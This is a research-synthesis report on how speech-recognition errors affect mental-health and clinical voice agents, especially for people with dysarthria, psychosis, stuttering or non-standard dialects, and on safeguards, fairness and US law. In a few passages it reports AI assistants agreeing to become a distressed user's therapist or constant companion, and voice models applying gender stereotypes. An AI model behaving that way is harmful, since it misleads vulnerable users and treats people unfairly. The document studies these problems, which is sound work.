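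Pandey, Morgan and colleagues (2025), in *Moving beyond word error rate to evaluate automatic speech recognition*, found higher word error rates, from 31% to 58%, in 50 speech samples from people with schizophrenia-spectrum disorders. This is the German study in which recognition was worse for people born outside Germany. Word error rates also varied with the severity of positive symptoms, such as hallucinations and delusions.

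Automatic recognition also made the speech look more coherent. Neighbouring parts of the automatic transcripts were more similar in meaning than those of the manual transcripts, and language measures from the automatic transcripts tracked symptoms less well. A decoder that replaces odd words with likely ones could have this effect. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work in which recognition errors made speech look less coherent, so the direction of the effect may depend on the recogniser and the task.

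People at risk of psychosis may not have the same problem. Hwang, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating ASR in a Clinical Context*, tested Whisper on 59 French psychiatric interviews. WER averaged 24% for people at risk and 27% for both patients not at risk and people in a first episode of psychosis, differences that could easily be due to chance. However, only seven people were in a first episode, and the scores included the psychiatrist's speech as well as the patients', which would make any difference between groups look smaller.

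Hwang and colleagues also found that Whisper often left out short words. They treated 11 of these as fillers and removed them from both sets of transcripts, which lowered average WER from 25% to 17%. But the 11 included "oui" and "non", the French for "yes" and "no". Many uses of these two words were probably just signs of listening, but some may have been a patient's whole answer to a question about symptoms, and the 17% figure excludes errors in those answers.

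### Mania, severe depression and medication

Mania may be the most important diagnosis that lacks a separate accuracy result. Its rapid speech and sudden changes of topic could both increase recognition errors. Seyedi's study included some people with manic disorders but grouped them with people who had psychosis.

Speech recognition is also largely untested on people with severe depression, who may speak very quietly, answer in single words or take several seconds to begin. They are less likely to volunteer for a 46-minute interview, and Seyedi excluded anyone who could not take part. The therapy recordings have a similar limit because they come from patients who attended scheduled appointments. A person who calls a health agent in a crisis may be crying, whispering or drunk, and none of these studies measured recognition under those conditions.

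Medication could contribute to the gap for schizophrenia. Antipsychotics can cause slurred or quiet speech, along with stiffness and slow movement similar to Parkinson's disease. All the patients in the Slovene study were taking antipsychotics and none of the healthy speakers had a psychiatric history, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of the illness from those of its treatment. Researchers could test this by recording the same patients before and after a change of dose, with the same microphone and task. If errors rose with the dose while symptoms improved, the drug would be the likelier cause.

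## What happens when a health agent acts on a wrong transcript?

The language model in a cascade responds to the transcript rather than to the patient's speech, so a transcription error can make the agent miss a crisis, raise a false alarm, reply to something the patient never said or put a false statement in the patient's record. Even a small increase in errors can cause harm. In a 2026 test, background noise that raised WER by less than one percentage point doubled the share of unsafe clinical notes. Nobody appears to have published a test of a mental-health voice agent with people who have impaired speech, so its failure rate for them is unknown.

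### From a wrong word to a wrong reply

Suppose a caller with slurred speech says "I've been cutting again", and the recogniser transcribes this as "I've been coughing again". A crisis filter, which flags messages that suggest suicide, self-harm or another emergency, does not flag the message. The language model writes a sensible reply about coughs, and the synthesiser speaks it. Every component after the recogniser has worked as intended, but the caller gets an odd answer to something that may have been hard to say, and may not mention it again.

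If the transcript drops the "not" from a caller's statement that they do not want to hurt themselves, the agent's safety filter can flag the statement, and the agent may break off the conversation to give an emergency number. A transcription hallucination can lead the agent to ask about a drug or a relative that the caller never mentioned. If the agent also saves a summary of the call, the error enters the patient's record, and the next clinician to read it may have no recording to check it against.

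Language models can repair some recognition errors. *Voice-Interactive Surgical Agent for Multimodal Patient Data Control* (2025) describes software that lets surgeons call up scans and patient data by voice. The recogniser sometimes wrote "city" for "CT" or "long" for "lung", and a language model corrected most of these mistakes, which helped the system succeed on 89.2% of commands. But the software performs only a limited set of actions, so a request for a "city" scan has one plausible reading. Patients talking to a health agent can say anything, so if the recogniser wrongly writes "I've been coughing again", the language model has no sign that the sentence needs correcting.

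A conversation can run smoothly even when the agent recognises very little. *Conversational AI in Cognitive and Social Training for People with Dementia*, a systematic review, describes a pair of robots whose conversations lasted almost 13 minutes on average despite a WER of 78%. That may be good enough for companionship, but it means that a long, friendly call is no evidence that the agent understood the caller.

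### Small errors that change the meaning

In *Beyond WER*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured how far recognition errors carry through to a clinical note. They mixed background noise into recordings of 272 consultations in which actors played the patients. Whisper large-v3 transcribed each version, and a Qwen language model with fixed settings turned the transcript into a structured note. GPT-5.2 then compared each note with a list of facts that doctors had checked. A note counted as unsafe if it contained an error that could plausibly put the patient at greater risk.

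| Steady background noise | WER | Unsafe notes |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 16.5% | 13.6% |
| Low | 17.3% | 27.2% |
| Medium | 18.0% | 25.7% |
| High | 20.6% | 40.4% |

The consultations lasted about 11 minutes on average. At a normal speaking rate, the increase in WER from low noise adds only about a dozen wrong words per consultation, but a single wrong word can change the clinical meaning. One transcript omitted "don't" from a patient's statement "I don't see that larger circular rash". In another, intense pain "for the last two hours" became pain "for the last two days", which makes it look less urgent. A third added "I take Metformin", a diabetes drug, to a patient's account of a sore ankle. Background speech did far more damage than steady noise, and even at its quietest level, 67% of the notes were unsafe.

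A language model did the grading, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The test also used noise rather than impaired speech, and impaired speech may cause different errors. But moderate or severe dysarthria raises WER by much more than this steady noise did, so there is little reason to expect safer notes for speakers with dysarthria.

Clinicians also find that WER is a poor guide to harm. In *WER is Unaware* (Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues, 2025), two eye doctors compared 298 patient utterances with their automatic transcripts. For each one, they judged whether the errors would change their understanding of the patient's condition and, if so, whether the clinical impact would be minimal or significant. They gave the same rating 79% of the time. Their kappa was 0.54, which is moderate agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Most disagreements were over whether an error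 had no impact or a minimal one, and the doctors settled them by discussion.

WER correlated only weakly with the final ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.21. Measures that compare meaning did better, but the best reached only 0.42. One patient, asked about swollen lips and a closing throat, answered "Not throat, but I can definitely feel something in the lips", with a few repetitions. The recogniser transcribed "not throat" as "not so". The WER was only 12%, but the doctors rated the impact as significant because the transcript no longer ruled out a sign of a life-threatening allergic reaction. Another patient's "been feeling fine" became "it's sitting fine", which kept the meaning despite a WER of 33%.

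Ellis and colleagues left out perfect transcripts and deliberately added bad ones, so the average WER was 51%. This makes the link between WER and harm look weaker than it would be across all of a patient's speech in ordinary use, which would include perfect transcripts that do no harm. The correlation still shows that, once a transcript contains errors, the number of errors is a poor guide to how serious they are.

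The researchers also built an automated judge from Gemini 2.5 Pro, using software to refine its instructions on some of the rated utterances. On 50 others, it matched the doctors' agreed ratings 90% of the time, while the two doctors' initial ratings matched those agreed ratings 94% and 80% of the time. With only 50 cases, the judge's true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from 82% to 96%. The judge needs the correct transcript for comparison, so developers can use it to test a recogniser before release but not to warn an agent during a call.

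Half of the 42 conversations in the study were live calls by Dora, an agent that phones patients after cataract surgery. Such evidence from a clinical agent in real use is rare. However, Ufonia, which makes Dora, employs most of the researchers, and nobody else can check the calls because the data are private. The study cannot show how often Dora's recogniser makes a serious error, because it included only utterances with errors.

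A newer metric, SITAR, tries to score the consequences of an error without running a large language model each time. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SITAR*, published in October, sort errors into three levels. At level 0 only the wording changes. At level 1 the listener takes something differently but the outcome stays the same, and at level 2 the outcome itself changes, as when "depart at fifteen" becomes "depart at fifty". The score that the metric learns to predict is

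S = β + Q/3

where β is the severity of the worst error, from 0 to 2 in steps of a third, and Q is a number below 1 that grows with the number of other errors. A pile of harmless slips therefore cannot outweigh one serious error, as it can with WER.

Two people labelled the severity of each error in a set of test transcripts, and the researchers used these labels to rank different transcripts of the same sentence. On average, SITAR put 84% of the transcript pairs in the same order. The test sentences came from fields such as finance, culture and public services, and neither they nor the training data were chosen to represent clinical or impaired speech. SITAR might rate "not so" for "not throat" as a serious error, but nobody has shown that it does. Like the automated judge, it needs a correct transcript.

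### False records

The best evidence on false records comes from medical scribes, programs that record a consultation and draft the clinical note. Burke and Schellmann (2024) reported in *OpenAI's transcription tool hallucinates more than any other, experts say* that over 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems had started using a scribe made by Nabla and built on a version of Whisper. By Nabla's estimate, the tool had transcribed 7 million visits. OpenAI had advised against using Whisper in "decision-making contexts". Nabla said that it was working on the problem of invented text and that clinicians had to approve each note. But Nabla erased the original audio, so a clinician who doubted a sentence could not go back and listen. It is unknown how many of those notes contained invented text.

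A scribe can also transcribe the words correctly but attribute them to the wrong speaker. *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* explains that a clinician's question can appear as the patient's statement. In psychiatry, "thoughts of ending your life?" could be recorded as something the patient reported. In *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, clinicians described correcting such mistakes, including a draft that attributed a spouse's transplant history to the patient.

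The language model that writes the note often copies plausible errors into it. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* tested two commercial scribes on staged consultations in which a human interpreter made scripted mistakes. More than half of the mistakes reached the notes, and mistakes in interpreting the patient got through more often than mistakes in interpreting the clinician. Speech recognisers pose the same difficulty for the model, because their errors can also produce plausible sentences that are false.

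Draper, Cox and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care*, compared seven commercial scribes and found that omissions were the main type of error, more common than false information. A follow-up by Draper, Leake and colleagues (2026), *AI-Generated Clinical Summaries*, tested one scribe with different accents and speech impairments. Neither the patient's accent (p = 0.851) nor the doctor's (p = 0.98) made a significant difference to the number of errors in the notes.

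This result is less reassuring than it seems. Most of the accented voices were synthetic. All of them spoke the same words, so the test covered pronunciation but not dialect grammar, which can do more damage where it occurs. With only five scenarios, the researchers could also have missed a moderate difference.

Impairment had a much clearer effect, though only for some conditions. The scribe transcribed public recordings of people with cleft palate or vowel disorders almost perfectly. It did much worse on phonological impairment (p < 0.001), in which a speaker drops or swaps whole groups of sounds, for example saying "tar" for "car". The recordings were not of consultations, so the researchers could measure word recognition but not the effect on a clinical note. The recordings also included no speakers with aphasia or with dysarthria acquired in adulthood.

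A clinician who was in the room can often spot a false or missing statement in a scribe's draft. When a patient alone talks to an agent, no clinician hears the conversation, and the agent has already replied by the time anyone reads the record.

### How likely is an agent to catch a disclosure?

A rough calculation shows how losses in transcription and detection combine. In the counselling sessions that Miner and colleagues studied, Google's recogniser got 83% of the words in the group that includes "death" and "suicide" right. Suppose that a crisis filter catches 95% of the disclosures whose key word survives, and none of the others. The chance of catching a disclosure that the patient makes once is then

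0.83 × 0.95 = 0.79

or 79%. A perfect filter would raise this only to 83%, so better recognition would help much more than a better filter.

Patients may mention suicidal thoughts more than once. If a patient mentioned them three times and recognition errors were independent, the chance of losing the key word every time would be 0.17³, or about 0.5%. The overall chance of detection would then be close to the filter's own 95%.

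But one speaker's errors are not independent. The same weak "k" that spoils "kill" in one sentence will often spoil it in the next, and the severely dysarthric TORGO speakers whom Alsayegh and Masood tested had very different average error rates. Imagine that the key word survives 90% of the time for nine callers in ten, but only 20% of the time for the tenth. The average is still 83%:

| Callers | Word survives one mention | Word survives at least once in three |
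|---|---|---|
| Nine in ten | 90% | 99.9% |
| One in ten | 20% | 49% |
| All callers | 83% | 95% |

Judged only by its average, a service would show a loss of 5% after three mentions, but callers in the smaller group would still go undetected about half the time. Even that estimate is optimistic, because the calculation treats each caller's errors as independent of one another.

The real figures could be better or worse. A good filter uses whole sentences, so it may recognise a crisis without the key word. But the words around the key word may also be wrong, which would make the filter less accurate than it is on clean text. The 83% comes from an old recogniser and mostly young students. Today's recognisers probably do better on such speakers, but not on people with severe dysarthria.

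Developers usually test filters on typed text, which leaves the effects of transcription errors unmeasured. In *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset*, Nelson, Wong and colleagues (2025), most of them Verily employees, tested a Verily filter on 1,800 simulated messages. It caught 99.0% of the crisis messages and let through 99.2% of the others. More than half of the messages contained errors in spelling, grammar or punctuation, and many used abbreviations such as "u" for "you".

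Typing errors are a poor substitute for recognition errors. A misspelt word such as "definately" usually still resembles the intended one, but a recogniser usually replaces a word with a different, correctly spelt one. When "cutting" becomes "coughing", the spelling gives no sign of the original word. A filter can therefore handle typos very well and still fail on transcripts.

Recognition errors could also add false alarms. Nelson and colleagues estimate that if 2% of messages came from people in crisis, about 28% of the filter's alarms would be false. In 10,000 messages, that means 198 correct alarms and about 78 false ones. If a recogniser made one in 200 harmless messages look alarming, it would add as many as 49 more false alarms.

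Tests of how chatbots respond to a crisis are also limited to written messages. Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues (2025), in *Between Help and Harm*, gave five language models 2,046 messages and found that all five handled indirect or ambiguous signs of risk poorly. A recognition error can make an explicit statement ambiguous, so these models may respond poorly even to a caller who stated the risk clearly. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) used messages written by a language model playing a user.

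In *Speech-based Psychological Crisis Assessment using LLMs*, Chiba, Luo and colleagues (2026) used automatic transcripts of 154 calls to a Chinese crisis hotline. A language model they trained on such transcripts sorted calls into no crisis, low crisis and medium-to-high crisis with 76% accuracy. They did not repeat the test with human transcripts, so it is unknown how many of the mistakes came from speech recognition. *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls* (2026) reports that milder suicidal thoughts were harder to distinguish in transcripts than high-risk ones. Neither study reports results for callers with impaired speech.

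### Do speech-native agents avoid the problem?

Speech-native models don't use a separate transcript, but they still have to identify the words, and they did no better than ordinary recognisers on severely dysarthric speech.

The voice carries useful information. Chiba and colleagues had a speech-native model describe how callers sounded, for example "trembling voice, obvious sobbing", and added the descriptions to the transcripts. Accuracy rose from 76% to 81%, although with so few calls the difference could be due to chance. A small speech-native model they trained to classify the audio directly reached only 56%. For now, a transcript with notes about the voice may work better than audio alone, but a larger model or more training calls could change that.

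In *Probing Warmth-Mediated Harm in Speech-Enabled LLMs for Mental-Health Conversations*, Kim, Jagdagdorj and colleagues (2026) compared spoken and written replies from OpenAI's gpt-realtime. They wrote 38 conversations, including eight about self-harm or suicide, in which a user discloses increasing distress and finally asks the model to become their therapist or a constant companion. The model agreed in 58% of the conversations when it replied in speech and 63% when it replied in text, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Most of the difference came from the self-harm conversations, where the model agreed more often in text.

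Eight scripts are too few to show that voice agents are safer in a crisis. The comparison also does not test recognition, because the user's side was the same clear synthetic voice in both conditions, without the hesitations of a distressed person. In a separate test, Kim and colleagues compared audio and text versions of 500 medical exam questions. Accuracy was 3.4 percentage points lower with audio, and 5.1 points lower when the question began with an expression of fear. The model may have misrecognised some medical terms, or it may reason less well in speech.

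A voice product can also give less protective advice even when it has recognized the words correctly. In July 2026, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026, *Not the Same Protector*) gave four assistants the same account of a quarrel that ended in a fall and a head injury, 30 times each by text and 30 times each by voice. In text, all four told the user to get medical care every time. By voice, Claude and Gemini each did so 25 times, GPT 21 times and Grok 10 times.

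Misrecognition is probably not the main reason that spoken replies left out advice to seek medical care. When the researchers sent recordings to Gemini, GPT and Grok models through the companies' developer interfaces, every reply recommended medical care. These were different versions from those in the consumer apps, however, so the comparison is imperfect. Shorter replies explain part of the gap, since Gemini's typical answer was 404 words in text but 44 by voice. But GPT's spoken answers were about as long as its written ones, and they still left out the advice in nine of 30 cases. The study used one story and speakers who were acting, so the rates may not apply to other emergencies. When a patient has impaired speech, an agent could miss some of their words and then give less advice about the rest.

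None of these studies included speakers with a known speech impairment. *VocalBench-DF* (2025) tested 22 speech-native models on disfluent speech, but it used artificially generated recordings. No study yet seems to have directly tested a mental-health voice agent with people who have speech impairments.

### Which safeguards would help?

An agent can repeat a key statement and ask for confirmation, for example "You said you've stopped taking your lithium. Is that right?" This should prevent many false alarms and false records. It helps much less with a missed crisis, because the agent has no reason to check a transcript that reads as harmless, such as "I've been coughing again". Developers could instead have the agent ask every caller directly about self-harm, which would not depend on recognising an earlier disclosure.

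The answer to a confirmation question is often a single word, and recognisers handle short answers badly. *Assessing the Reliability, Accuracy, and Relevance of Artificial Intelligence Speech Recognition*, a scoping review, reports that recognition failed for more than 94% of "yes/no" cues. The figure is so high that it may refer mainly to sounds such as "mm-hm" and "uh-uh". Even so, a spoken "no" is weak evidence that someone is safe. A key press or an on-screen button would be more reliable for callers who can use one. Confirming every sentence would also exhaust someone who finds speaking hard, so an agent should ask for confirmation only on matters such as self-harm, drugs, doses and allergies.

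Many recognisers supply a confidence score, and an agent can ask the caller to repeat anything below a threshold. This works only if wrong words get low scores. A decoder that has replaced an unclear word with a likely one may give the replacement a high score, so developers need to check the scores on atypical speech before relying on them. A strict threshold would also make the agent ask people with severe dysarthria to repeat almost everything, often with the same result. After two failed attempts, the agent should offer another way to communicate.

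Some safeguards cannot detect speech recognition errors because they check notes only against the transcript. Jiang and colleagues required their note-writing model to support each important statement with an exact quotation from the transcript, and deleted statements without one. In loud steady noise, this reduced unsafe notes from 40% to 33%. The check removes claims that the language model made up, but if the recogniser wrongly transcribes a patient as saying "I take Metformin", the quotation matches the transcript and the false statement stays in the note.

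Agents that wait longer before responding or timing out would help people who need time to find or produce a word. In *Exploring Speech and Language Therapists' Perspectives of Voice-Assisted Technology*, therapists reported that voice devices timed out on people with dysarthria and often failed to recognise their speech, even when the therapist could understand it. Waiting longer makes every reply slower, so the user or a carer should probably be able to adjust the wait. A mental-health agent should also allow long silences before ending a call, since a caller may stop speaking in the middle of a disclosure.

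A text option avoids the recogniser. The dementia review found that people responded well to a touchscreen, while recognition failures reduced their trust in a system and their intention to use it. For people who cannot easily type, large buttons such as "I need help now" would be easier to use than a keyboard. The agent should offer these buttons from the start, because a caller it cannot understand may be unable to ask for them.

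Handing the call to a person is the most important safeguard, but it often depends on the same transcript. If an agent transfers callers only when its filter detects a crisis, it will not transfer callers whose crisis it failed to transcribe. Repeated recognition failure should therefore be enough to trigger a transfer. The person who takes over may also struggle to understand severe dysarthria, but can notice that something is wrong, ask again and take more time. That person should receive the recording along with the transcript, because transcription errors may be why the caller needed a person's help.

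## Who bears the errors, and who is responsible for them?

The people whose speech is recognised worst bear most of the burden of recognition errors. They repeat themselves, change how they speak, ask a relative to take over or give up, and many of them also find typing hard. Developers and health organisations are in the best position to prevent the errors, but US laws on disability, health discrimination and AI therapy don't appear to require either of them to test a voice agent by speech condition or dialect. The EU AI Act comes closest to requiring this, but the relevant duties don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

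### Four kinds of harm

Some callers get worse service, for example advice about the wrong drug. Others lose access altogether because the agent never recognizes their speech well enough to book an appointment. A false entry in a patient's record can affect their care years after a call that seemed to go well. Callers also bear the burden of repeating themselves, even when the agent eventually recognizes what they said.

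No single measure covers all four. Suppose 100 people with severe dysarthria call a service and 60 hang up within a minute. If the developer calculates WER only from completed calls, the result covers only the 40 who stayed, who are probably the easiest to recognise. The service looks better because the others left. Developers should therefore count abandoned calls as failures.

Gerlach-Houck, Herring and colleagues, who work on voice technology for people who stutter, list similar harms outside healthcare, such as incorrect charges and unfair screening of job applicants. A reader of their article described how a phone system's prompt brings on a block. The system then prompts again, which adds stress and causes more blocking, until the caller gives up or the system stops prompting.

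### What users report

*Aligning Stuttered-Speech Research with End-User Needs* (Toyin, Apampa and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 40 people who stutter and 30 speech therapists. About 42% of those who stutter did not use voice AI, and those who did often complained that assistants stopped listening during blocks, repetitions or long pauses. Most rated their stuttering as mild to moderate but said it became much worse under pressure or with certain people, so a recogniser that copes with their relaxed speech could fail them in a crisis call. The 42% figure is not a reliable estimate for everyone who stutters, because the survey recruited through therapists' networks, and some of the non-users may not want voice technology.

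Liang and Wassink (2026), in *This Wasn't Made for Me*, surveyed 215 speakers of under-represented dialects in Atlanta, Miami Beach, Tucson and the Gulf Coast. When a system failed to understand them, 83% repeated themselves. At the three sites where participants were asked about these responses, 73% spoke louder and 71% slowed down. Half of all participants said they stopped using the technology. Since all participants still used voice technology regularly, this probably often meant giving up on one device or task. The survey had no comparison group, and speakers of standard English sometimes have to repeat themselves too.

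Participants in the interviews described harms that WER does not measure. One in Atlanta said, "I feel inadequate speaking my own first language." Another, on the Gulf Coast, described putting on a "white voice" for Siri. Several blamed themselves even though they knew that developers had not designed the systems for people like them. Self-blame could be especially harmful to someone who calls a mental-health service because they already feel worthless.

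In a study of dysarthria, *Exploring the Perceptions of Voice-Assisted Technology as a Tool for Speech*, Mills, Duffy and colleagues (2025) held focus groups with eight people with Parkinson's disease and seven carers. Smart speakers missed quiet speech and began answering before people had finished. One carer said her partner repeats a request, gets frustrated and then says to her, "tell that thing to do it". Relying on her matters little when he wants to turn on a light, but in a mental-health call he would have to describe his symptoms through her.

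Some participants also found it helpful that the device made them speak louder and more clearly. That may be useful practice at home, but a person in distress should not have to practise their speech to get help. The study included only people who had used voice assistants, so it provides little evidence about those who never managed to use one.

There is even less evidence from people with aphasia. In *R-SPEAK, an AI-Based Smartphone App to Enhance Communication*, Al-Tamimi, Andrews and colleagues (2026) interviewed four people with aphasia and one carer about an app that suggests complete sentences based on what the user said and lets the user choose the one they meant. The four people with aphasia rated its usability at 75 out of 100 on average and had high hopes for it, while clinicians were more cautious. However, the prototype used prepared questions about booking a holiday, which are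 much easier to anticipate than what a patient might tell a health agent. In a project at City St George's, University of London, four people with aphasia helped make videos about using Alexa. The videos show both successes and failures, but four people are too few to show how common either is.

### Why typing is often no alternative

Conditions that impair speech often affect the hands or written language too. Another carer in the Parkinson's study said her husband could not use his phone because of his tremor. Aphasia often makes writing difficult, and a stroke can add to this difficulty by weakening a hand. *Design Probes for AI-Driven AAC* (2025), which includes interviews with people with aphasia, concludes that speech input could make communication tools more accessible to them.

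The pattern extends beyond these two conditions. In *Developing accessible speech technology with users with dysarthric speech*, sixty-six people with atypical speech tested Voiceitt, an app designed for people with dysarthria. Most also had physical, sensory or cognitive impairments. Alsayegh and Masood call the result a paradox, because the people who would gain most from voice control are often those whose speech it cannot recognise.

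Other people do better with a screen. In *Deaf and Hard of Hearing Access to Intelligent Personal Assistants* (2026), one participant said speaking had been "a struggle" and found a touch interface easier. A text option therefore helps many callers, but speech recognition still needs to improve.

### Which standard of fairness?

Suppose that 95% of a service's callers have typical speech and 5% have severe dysarthria, and that everyone speaks for the same length of time. The service can choose between three recognisers with these invented error rates:

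| Recogniser | WER, typical speech | WER, severe dysarthria | Average WER |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3% | 60% | 5.9% |
| B | 5% | 30% | 6.3% |
| C | 35% | 35% | 35.0% |

If the service wants the lowest average error rate, it will choose A. Callers with dysarthria are only 5% of the total, so halving their errors does not make up for two extra points for everyone else. If it wants equal error rates, it will choose C, which is worse than B for both groups. Comparing error rates helps reveal a gap between groups, but a service that aims only for equality can achieve it by treating everyone badly.

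If the service chooses a recogniser by its results for the worst-served group, it will choose B. But B still gets nearly a third of that group's words wrong, so it could be the best available and still be unsafe. A minimum standard sets an error limit that every group must meet. With a limit of 15%, none of the three recognisers would be acceptable for callers with severe dysarthria, and the service would have to offer those callers something else.

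A minimum standard suits a health agent best, because the main danger is a failure severe enough to hide what the patient said. But whether the standard catches such failures depends on how the tester defines the groups. If 80% of callers with dysarthria have mild impairments and a WER of 5%, and 20% have severe impairments and a WER of 60%, the average for dysarthria is 16%. A recogniser that is useless to one in five of these callers would then pass a 20% limit. Testers therefore need to separate levels of severity, even though this makes the groups smaller and the results less certain.

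The limit should apply to more than WER. A developer could also measure the share of self-harm disclosures that the agent misses in each group, and the share of calls that end before the caller gets what they need.

### Replies that depend on the voice

Even if a speech-native model recognizes everyone's words equally well, differences in voice may lead it to respond differently to two people who say the same thing.

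In *Greater accessibility can amplify discrimination in generative AI*, Holtermann, Bui and colleagues (2026) tested eight such models on 1,370 recordings in which men and women said the same things. They asked the models to choose the term that better described the speaker from pairs such as "lawyer" and "legal assistant", or "logical" and "emotional". Several models favoured the stereotype. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most biased, the odds of choosing the stereotypically male job were about 1.9 times as high for a male voice as for a female one. When the researchers gave it the same words as text, with a typically male or female name, the ratio was about 1.3.

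Voice increased the bias in every model except GPT-4o Audio. Three models showed no significant bias, but two of them could hardly tell male voices from female ones. Models that recognised gender better tended to be more biased, so a developer who improves a model's understanding of voices could also make it more biased.

The test is clear evidence that some models react to the voice itself, but weaker evidence of how they would behave in healthcare. Patients do not ask an agent to choose between "logical" and "emotional", and a forced choice can expose a tendency that seldom affects ordinary replies. But the bias also appeared when models wrote short profiles of the speakers, so the forced choice cannot fully explain it. A model that associates women's voices with emotion might be more likely to attribute a woman's chest pain to anxiety, but the study did not test medical advice.

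It did not test impaired speech or African American English either. A model might treat slurred speech as a sign of drunkenness, or long pauses as a sign of confusion. A basic cascade should avoid this bias, but its transcript may still contain dialect grammar, which could affect the language model's response.

Holtermann and colleagues also surveyed 1,000 people in the United States. A third said they would use chatbots more if they could speak to them, but 44% would avoid a voice system that inferred traits such as gender or ethnicity to shape its answers. Strong concern was more common among people who had never used a chatbot (43%) than among daily users (8%). Voice input is meant to attract new users, but such inferences could deter many of them.

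### Should a service use an imperfect agent where care is scarce?

One argument for using a flawed conversational health agent is that, for many callers, the realistic alternative is a long wait or no help at all. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care* reports that more than half of US counties have no psychiatric services and that the country meets only 27% of the estimated need for mental-health care. Alison Darcy, who founded the chatbot company Woebot Health, argues in the same publication that AI should meet the same standards as other digital treatments, not higher ones.

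Darcy cites early results from a New Jersey health provider, where patients were about four times as likely to follow up with Woebot as to complete an ordinary referral. More than three-quarters of their sessions took place outside clinic hours. An agent may therefore reach people whom clinics miss. But the figures come from the company that makes Woebot. Woebot's users also typed their messages, so speech recognition errors could not have affected the results.

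An agent can leave some callers worse off, even if it helps most of them. Suppose the staff of a phone line answer 40% of calls and understand everyone they speak to. They are replaced by an agent that answers every call and understands most callers 95% of the time, but those with severe dysarthria only 20% of the time. Most callers' chance of being understood rises from 40% to 95%, while the chance for those with severe dysarthria falls from 40% to 20%. The academy mentions a systematic review that warns of a two-tier system, in which disadvantaged people get only AI while others keep access to human care.

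The case for withholding the agent is that it is unsafe for people it cannot understand, who may not find out in time. Arthur Kleinman, a psychiatrist and anthropologist, argues in the academy's publication that AI should support human carers and never replace them. He expects businesses to promote AI as a cheaper substitute, and calls it naive to assume that policy can stop it from worsening inequality.

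But withholding the agent also harms people. In the example, 55 of every 100 other callers would lose help, including some who cannot type. Some would probably turn to a general chatbot with no connection to a clinic.

Much of the disagreement is about whether the agent adds to human care or replaces it. Suppose 5% of callers have severe dysarthria, and the existing staff stay and take over every call the agent cannot understand. About nine calls in 100 then need a transfer, and the staff can answer 40 in 100. Everyone is better off, provided that the agent detects its failures or callers can reach a person without relying on the recogniser. The case for deployment is strong under these conditions, but weak if the organisation plans to pay for the agent by cutting staff.

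Marian Croak, a Google executive, suggests first evaluating lower-risk uses, such as transcribing sessions and gathering information from new patients. These uses are riskier than they seem for patients with atypical speech, because an error in the intake form can mislead every clinician who reads it, and the patient may never see the form.

### Who should answer for an error?

Simon Fraser University researcher Zoha Khawaja surveyed 13 people, including clinicians, ethicists and patients, about voice AI in mental-health care. Of those surveyed, 83% agreed that healthcare practitioners should be accountable when use of the technology causes harm (Stubbs, 2025, *Pressing need for ethical and regulatory oversight of therapeutic voice AI*). Khawaja considers it unrealistic to give already overburdened clinicians the ultimate responsibility and wants developers and regulators to share it. The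 survey was very small and mainly concerned software that analyses the voice for signs of illness, but the question of who is accountable also applies to conversational agents.

It makes most sense to hold responsible those who could have prevented the error. A developer can test the recogniser on different kinds of speech and publish the results. A health organisation decides whether to buy it, which patients must use it and whether to keep a staffed phone line. A clinician who receives a fluent transcript without the recording usually cannot tell that it is wrong, so holding that clinician responsible would do little to prevent the next error. It is more reasonable to hold a clinician responsible for ignoring an obvious contradiction.

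### What the law requires

In 2025, UC Santa Cruz's *Workshop aims to create speech AI for all* noted that no law required speech AI to work equally well for different speakers before it was used on government sites. The main US health laws contain no such requirement either.

The Americans with Disabilities Act requires public services and most private health providers to communicate as effectively with people who have speech disabilities as with others, within limits of cost and practicality. Its regulations also require automated phone systems to work with relay services, including those in which a trained operator repeats the words of a caller with impaired speech. A clinic whose agent cannot understand a patient must therefore usually offer another effective way to communicate, but it can do so without measuring the agent's error rate.

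Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act imposes similar duties on organisations that receive federal money. In May 2026, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS, 2026) gave the organisations it funds another year to meet accessibility standards for websites and mobile apps. Those standards cover features such as captions and keyboard control, but they do not set a limit on speech recognition errors.

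**Section 1557** of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in federally funded health programmes. A 2024 rule applies the ban to "patient care decision support tools" (McDermott Will & Emery, *10 Takeaways From Section 1557 Nondiscrimination Protections*). An agent that helps decide how urgently a patient needs care probably counts as such a tool, while one that only books appointments may not. The rule also has separate sections on effective communication and accessible technology (GovInfo).

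The Salus Group's *HHS Issues New Rule to Strengthen Nondiscrimination Protections* says that organisations must take steps to identify and reduce discrimination when they use AI for care. The rule's wording is narrower, requiring them to look for risky tools only among those that use race, disability or another protected trait as an input. A speech recogniser takes in only sound, so a clinic could argue that it has no duty to check the recogniser, even though the general ban on discrimination still applies.

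In October 2025, a federal court struck down the rule's provisions on gender identity, but the rest of the rule remains in force (Federal Register, 2026). HHS said in June 2026 that it would keep enforcing the protections for race, national origin, age and disability.

Dialect speakers have lost some protection under a related law, Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers race, colour and national origin but not disability. KFF's *HHS's Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) describes a new HHS rule that removes disparate impact as a test of discrimination. Under that test, a policy that treats everyone alike can still be discriminatory if it harms one group much more. A recogniser that makes twice as many errors on Black patients is a typical case, because the difference can be unintended. Section 1557 relies on Title VI for its ban on racial discrimination,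 so the rule may also weaken claims under Section 1557.

These laws mostly apply to the health provider, but the developer holds most of the test data. Before buying a system, a hospital can require the developer to share results for each speech condition and dialect. Patients can complain to HHS, but those who never see the transcript may not know it contains errors.

Illinois, Nevada and Utah passed laws on AI therapy in 2025. Illinois bars AI from conducting therapy and requires written consent before a therapist uses AI on a recorded or transcribed session. Nevada prohibits companies from offering AI as a provider of professional mental-health care. Utah allows mental-health chatbots but requires them to disclose that they are not human, and restricts the use of personal data. As passed, none of the three laws requires tests on atypical or dialect speech.

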